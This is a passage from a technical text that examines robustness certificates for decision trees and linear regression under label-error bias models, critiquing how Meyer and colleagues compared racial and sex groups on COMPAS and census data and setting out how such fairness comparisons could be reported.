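Unusual settings are also worth testing, because the error in auto_LiRPA appeared only when the distance between blocks differed from their width. For Antidote-P, the tester could set the number of wrong labels above the number of records with a given label, use a condition that no record meets, or combine several kinds of error.

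A tester can check a very small dataset completely. The nine hiring records can be labeled in $2^9 = 512$ ways. The tester can train a tree on each labeling and store its predictions for every score from 0 to 9, noting any that depend on how the learner breaks ties. These 512 trees are enough to determine robustness for every labeling and every limit on the number of wrong labels, because changing labels always produces another of the 512 labelings. For each limit, the tester can then compare the certifier's verdicts with the truth in all 5,120 combinations of labeling and score. With only nine records, the tester could trace any false certificate by hand.

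## Using proofs and counterexamples to compare groups of people

Antidote-P certifies predictions for some groups of people more often than others. When 0.4% of the COMPAS labels might be wrong, Meyer and colleagues could certify predictions for 50.4% of White women and 38.8% of White men, but for no Black people. They found a similar pattern when records might be missing. On Adult Income the differences were much smaller, though the rate for Black men was about five percentage points below the others.

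The gap on COMPAS could mean that Black defendants' predictions are more vulnerable to label errors, or that the tool's intervals are too wide in the cases that matter for those defendants. Meyer and colleagues used random testing to find out which. With 3% of the labels in doubt, they found counterexamples for 50% of the Black women in their sample, 37% of the Black men, 29% of the White women and 27% of the White men. They took this to suggest that the differences are "inherent to the data, rather than a property of the abstraction".

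### The argument step by step

Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool certifies fewer Black people than White people.
2. Either more Black people have fragile predictions, or the intervals are imprecise in a way that affects Black people more.
3. Random testing retrains real trees and uses no intervals, so imprecise intervals cannot affect its results.
4. Random testing found counterexamples for a larger share of Black people.
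5. Therefore the gap comes from the data.

Premise 3 is correct and is a good reason to use a search here. Premise 2 is too narrow, because both causes could operate at once. The data might account for five points of the gap and the intervals for the rest. The search could then support the claim that some of the gap is real, but not the claim that all of it is.

Premise 4 holds for race, but the same reasoning fails for sex. The tool certified White women more often than White men, by almost 12 points. If the data explained that gap, the search should have found fewer counterexamples for White women than for White men, but it found slightly more. Among Black people, the search found more counterexamples for women than for men, and the tool certified neither group.

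### How few people the comparison rests on

The mismatch between White women and White men may be due to chance, because the sample contained only 100 people. In Responsibly's *Demo*, an online walkthrough of the COMPAS data, the 6,172 defendants include 549 Black women, 2,626 Black men, 482 White women and 1,621 White men. Meyer and colleagues probably used the same version of the data, because their training set of 4,629 is exactly three-quarters of 6,172. If so, a random sample of 100 would contain about nine Black women and eight White women.

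The table assumes group sizes close to these that also reproduce the published percentages. Other sizes would fit as well.

| Group | Certified at 0.4% | Counterexample found at 3% | Assumed count | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0% | 50% | 4 of 8 | 16–84% |
| Black men | 0% | 37% | 16 of 43 | 23–53% |
| White women | 50.4% | 29% | 2 of 7 | 4–71% |
| White men | 38.8% | 27% | 7 of 26 | 12–48% |

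On these assumptions, the search found counterexamples for 20 of 51 Black people (39%) and 9 of 33 White people (27%). The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 32. If race made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Meyer and colleagues also found more counterexamples for Black people under other bias models, but if they tested the same 100 people each time, those results add little evidence.

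Even these intervals may be too narrow. Because the 100 results are not independent, one more altered tree could have changed a group's percentage sharply.

A larger sample would have taken almost no extra work. The 1,543 defendants left over from training would include roughly 790 Black and 530 White people, and the same 10,000 retrained trees could have classified them all. The margin of error on the racial gap would then have been about 5 points instead of 20.

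### Two measures at two different levels

The certified rates are for 0.4% wrong labels, but the falsified rates are for 3%. At 3%, the tool certified nobody, so there was no gap between groups in certified rates to explain. At 0.5%, the tested level closest to 0.4%, random testing found counterexamples for only 4 of the 100 people. Even if all four were Black, about 92% of the Black people in the sample would have no known counterexample.

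The two methods can establish a gap together, but only at the same level. Let $r_W$ and $r_B$ be the true robust shares of White and Black people, $c_W$ the certified share of White people and $f_B$ the falsified share of Black people. Since at least $c_W$ of the White people are robust and at most $1 - f_B$ of the Black people are,

$$r_W - r_B \;\ge\; c_W + f_B - 1$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the gap is real, however imprecise the certifier and however weak the search. At 0.4%, the tool certified about 41% of White people, weighting men and women by their numbers. A search would therefore have to find counterexamples for more than about 59% of Black people at that level to prove a gap. The published results are far from meeting this threshold, and are compatible with a large gap, no gap or a gap in the other direction.

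### How the tool could have produced the zero

Meyer and colleagues also offer an explanation based directly on the data. The same question best separates the labels in every combination of race and sex, but it works better for White women (impurity of 0.41 per record) than for Black people (0.46). However, the learner does not train a separate tree for each group. In a tree with one question, everyone on the same side shares the same label counts, so the calculation does not use how well the question separates labels within a person's own group. The groups can still differ in robustness if their members tend to give different answers to the questions that might replace the best one.

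The exact zero for Black defendants suggests which questions those were. For a tree with one question, whether a person gets a certificate depends only on their answers to the questions that the tool has not ruled out. If these covered only matters such as age and earlier offences, a Black and a White defendant with the same answers would get the same result from the tool. It would then be surprising if 41% of White defendants got a certificate and none of several hundred Black defendants did. The remaining questions therefore probably included race itself or something closely tied to it.

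That question may have remained only because the intervals were wide. At 0.4%, 18 labels may be wrong. By the published formulas, each question's cost interval then extends about $4 \times 18 = 72$ to either side of its actual cost, so the tool keeps every question that costs up to about 144 more than the best one, or 0.03 more per record across 4,629 records. The best question costs about 0.45 per record, so the tool keeps questions that cost up to 0.48. Asking no question would cost about 0.50, so a question can remain even if it hardly separates the labels.

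Real label changes have a much smaller effect. If no group is more lopsided than 70 to 30, one flip changes a question's cost by at most about 0.8. Eighteen flips can then bring two questions closer by at most about 29, compared with the 144 that the intervals allow. If a question about race cost more than the best question by an amount between these two limits, no dataset in the bias set would lead the learner to choose it, and the zero for Black defendants could come from the abstraction. Anyone with the data could check this by printing the questions that remain at 0.4% and their actual costs.

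### A search can also favour one group

Random testing has no intervals, but it can still miss more counterexamples in one group than in another. In the earlier leaf example, leads of 30 and 50 are both fragile, but 10,000 random draws will usually reverse a lead of 30 and almost never a lead of 50. If most of one group were in leaves with a lead of 30 and most of the other in leaves with a lead of 50, the measured fragility of the two groups would differ greatly even though every prediction in both was fragile.

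Such a result would still show that random errors change one group's predictions more easily, but it could not explain a gap in certificates.

### Exact answers for COMPAS

The exact method for linear regression avoids both problems, because it proves robustness or finds a counterexample for every input. Meyer and colleagues applied it to COMPAS in 2022 and reported these percentages of robust predictions by race:

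| Group | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 96.9 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 71.9 | 49.5 | 40.3 | 28.9 | 1.3 |
| White | 93.7 | 83.1 | 74.8 | 73.0 | 66.9 | 56.6 | 37.0 | 17.7 |

Black defendants have the higher rate up to 0.75%. The rates are almost equal at 1%, and White defendants have a clearly higher rate from 1.5% to 5%. More White than Black defendants have a prediction that very few label errors could overturn, but more also have a prediction that many errors would not change.

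A gap at one level may not appear at another. At 3%, the linear model has counterexamples for 71% of Black and 63% of White defendants, a gap in the same direction as the one from random testing. But at both 0.25% and 0.5%, Black defendants are slightly more robust, so the gap at 3% is a poor basis for explaining one at 0.4%. The differences at low levels are only a few points and could partly be chance, but they give no sign of a gap as large as the one in Antidote-P's certificates. This shows only that the data do not produce such a gap under every learning algorithm. The tree's gap could still be real, since trees and linear models can behave differently.

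### Small groups in census data

Meyer and colleagues also compared racial groups in census data from five US states, where the linear model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Black people make up about 24% of the training records in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, but only 2.6% in Wisconsin and 1.4% in Oregon. The racial gaps in robustness were small in the first three states and large in the other two. Meyer and colleagues suggest that better representation in the training data makes a group's predictions more robust.

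A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. If a regression has a separate term for each racial group, the average prediction for each group's training records equals the average of their labels. Oregon has about 245 Black training records, and 0.1% of its 17,537 labels is 17. Changing 17 of the Black residents' labels in the same direction moves their average prediction by 7 percentage points. Georgia has about 9,700 Black training records, and 0.1% of its labels is 40, so the same attack moves the average by only 0.4 percentage points.

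States differ in more than their racial make-up, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of representation. Meyer and colleagues came closer with an experiment on artificial data. When they made the minority a smaller share of the population, its robustness rate fell and varied more between test sets, while the majority's rate rose only slightly.

COMPAS fits the pattern less well, since Black defendants are its largest group. When Meyer and colleagues selected a subset with equal numbers of Black and White defendants, the rate for White defendants rose and the average rate for Black defendants stayed the same. But the subset was smaller than the full dataset, and they had already found that shrinking COMPAS lowers robustness, so the effect of balancing the groups is hard to separate from the effect of using less data.

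In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, Meyer and colleagues report more varied results for the same five states. Black people had higher robustness rates than White people in Georgia and Louisiana, and far lower rates in Oregon. Men had higher rates than women in every state except Wisconsin, sometimes by more than 20 points. Gaps that large are unlikely to come from a shortage of records for women, so representation can't be the whole explanation.

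More records also don't necessarily make predictions fairer. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that underrepresentation alone had no clear effect on fairness. When the disadvantaged group's labels were biased, adding more of its records sometimes reduced fairness. More data can strengthen the biased pattern a model learns, so its predictions may be robust but wrong.

### How the bias model can remove or reverse a gap

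The gaps so far all come from bias models in which anyone's label may be wrong. A targeted bias model can produce completely different gaps. On COMPAS, Meyer and colleagues tried two targeted models of the same injustice. In one, the police and courts treated Black people too harshly, so only the positive labels of Black defendants (those recorded as reoffending) are in doubt. In the other, the police and courts treated White people too leniently, so only the negative labels of White defendants are in doubt.

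Under the first model, Antidote-P certified about half of every group at 0.4%. A gap opened at higher levels. From 1.1% to at least 10.8%, the tool certified 32.9% of White people and no Black people. Meyer and colleagues say this gap could come from either the data or the abstraction. Under the second model, the gap nearly disappeared, and Black men, previously among the least robust, had the highest certification rate.

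The direction of the errors may explain part of this. Under the first model, only positive labels are in doubt, so if the tree's split stays fixed, correcting labels can overturn a prediction that someone will reoffend but not a prediction that he won't. The reverse is true under the second model, where only negative labels are in doubt. If the tree predicts reoffending more often for Black defendants, predictions for them will tend to be less robust than those for White defendants under the first model, and more robust under the second.

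Targeting also matters because a model may use different patterns for different groups. When Meyer and colleagues allowed errors only in the negative labels of Black people in the census data, robustness rose modestly for Black people and greatly for White people. In general, the group whose labels were not in doubt gained more. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a related effect in classifiers that diagnose disease from images. The experimenters relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. When the model could not easily tell the groups apart, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the mislabelled group benefited from the other group's correct labels. Accuracy for the mislabelled group fell more as the groups became easier to tell apart.

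A targeted bias model can also have fewer eligible labels than its limit would allow to change. With up to 12% of the income labels in doubt, no prediction was robust when anyone's label could be wrong. When only Black people's negative labels could be wrong, over 95% of predictions were robust, largely because Black people accounted for fewer than 2% of the records. The limit was still 12%, but far fewer labels could change. A comparison between bias models should therefore give the number of eligible labels as well as the limit.

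Targeted models can still be legitimate. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) bases its whole method on one, which assumes systematic mislabelling of a protected minority. But if one description of discrimination produces a gap and another removes it, a tester who reports only one of them is also choosing whether the report shows a gap.

### What a fair comparison should report

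For each group, a tester should report the certified, falsified and unresolved counts at the same limit on errors. These counts give a range for the true gap in robustness between groups. Suppose the tester certifies 52% of group A and falsifies 20%, and certifies 30% of group B and falsifies 55%. Then 52–80% of group A is robust and 30–45% of group B is, so the gap is between 7 and 50 percentage points.

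The crossing rates on COMPAS show that one level isn't enough. The tester should give the rates at several levels or, with an exact method, the distribution of certified radii in each group. The report should include more than one plausible bias model, chosen before anyone sees the results. If one injustice can be framed in two ways, the report should cover both.

The report should also explain how the search drew its altered datasets. In a test with artificial data, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that measured disagreement depended on whether the models were trained on the same, resampled or entirely new records. The 10,000 models trained on the same 8,000 records behaved alike even where the classes overlapped. For decision trees, the tester should also say how many different retrained trees produced the counterexamples,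 since a group's whole falsified rate may depend on a single tree.

Finally, the tester should separate the results by prediction. On COMPAS, a robust prediction may be that a defendant will reoffend, so a group with many such predictions could have a high robustness rate without being better off.
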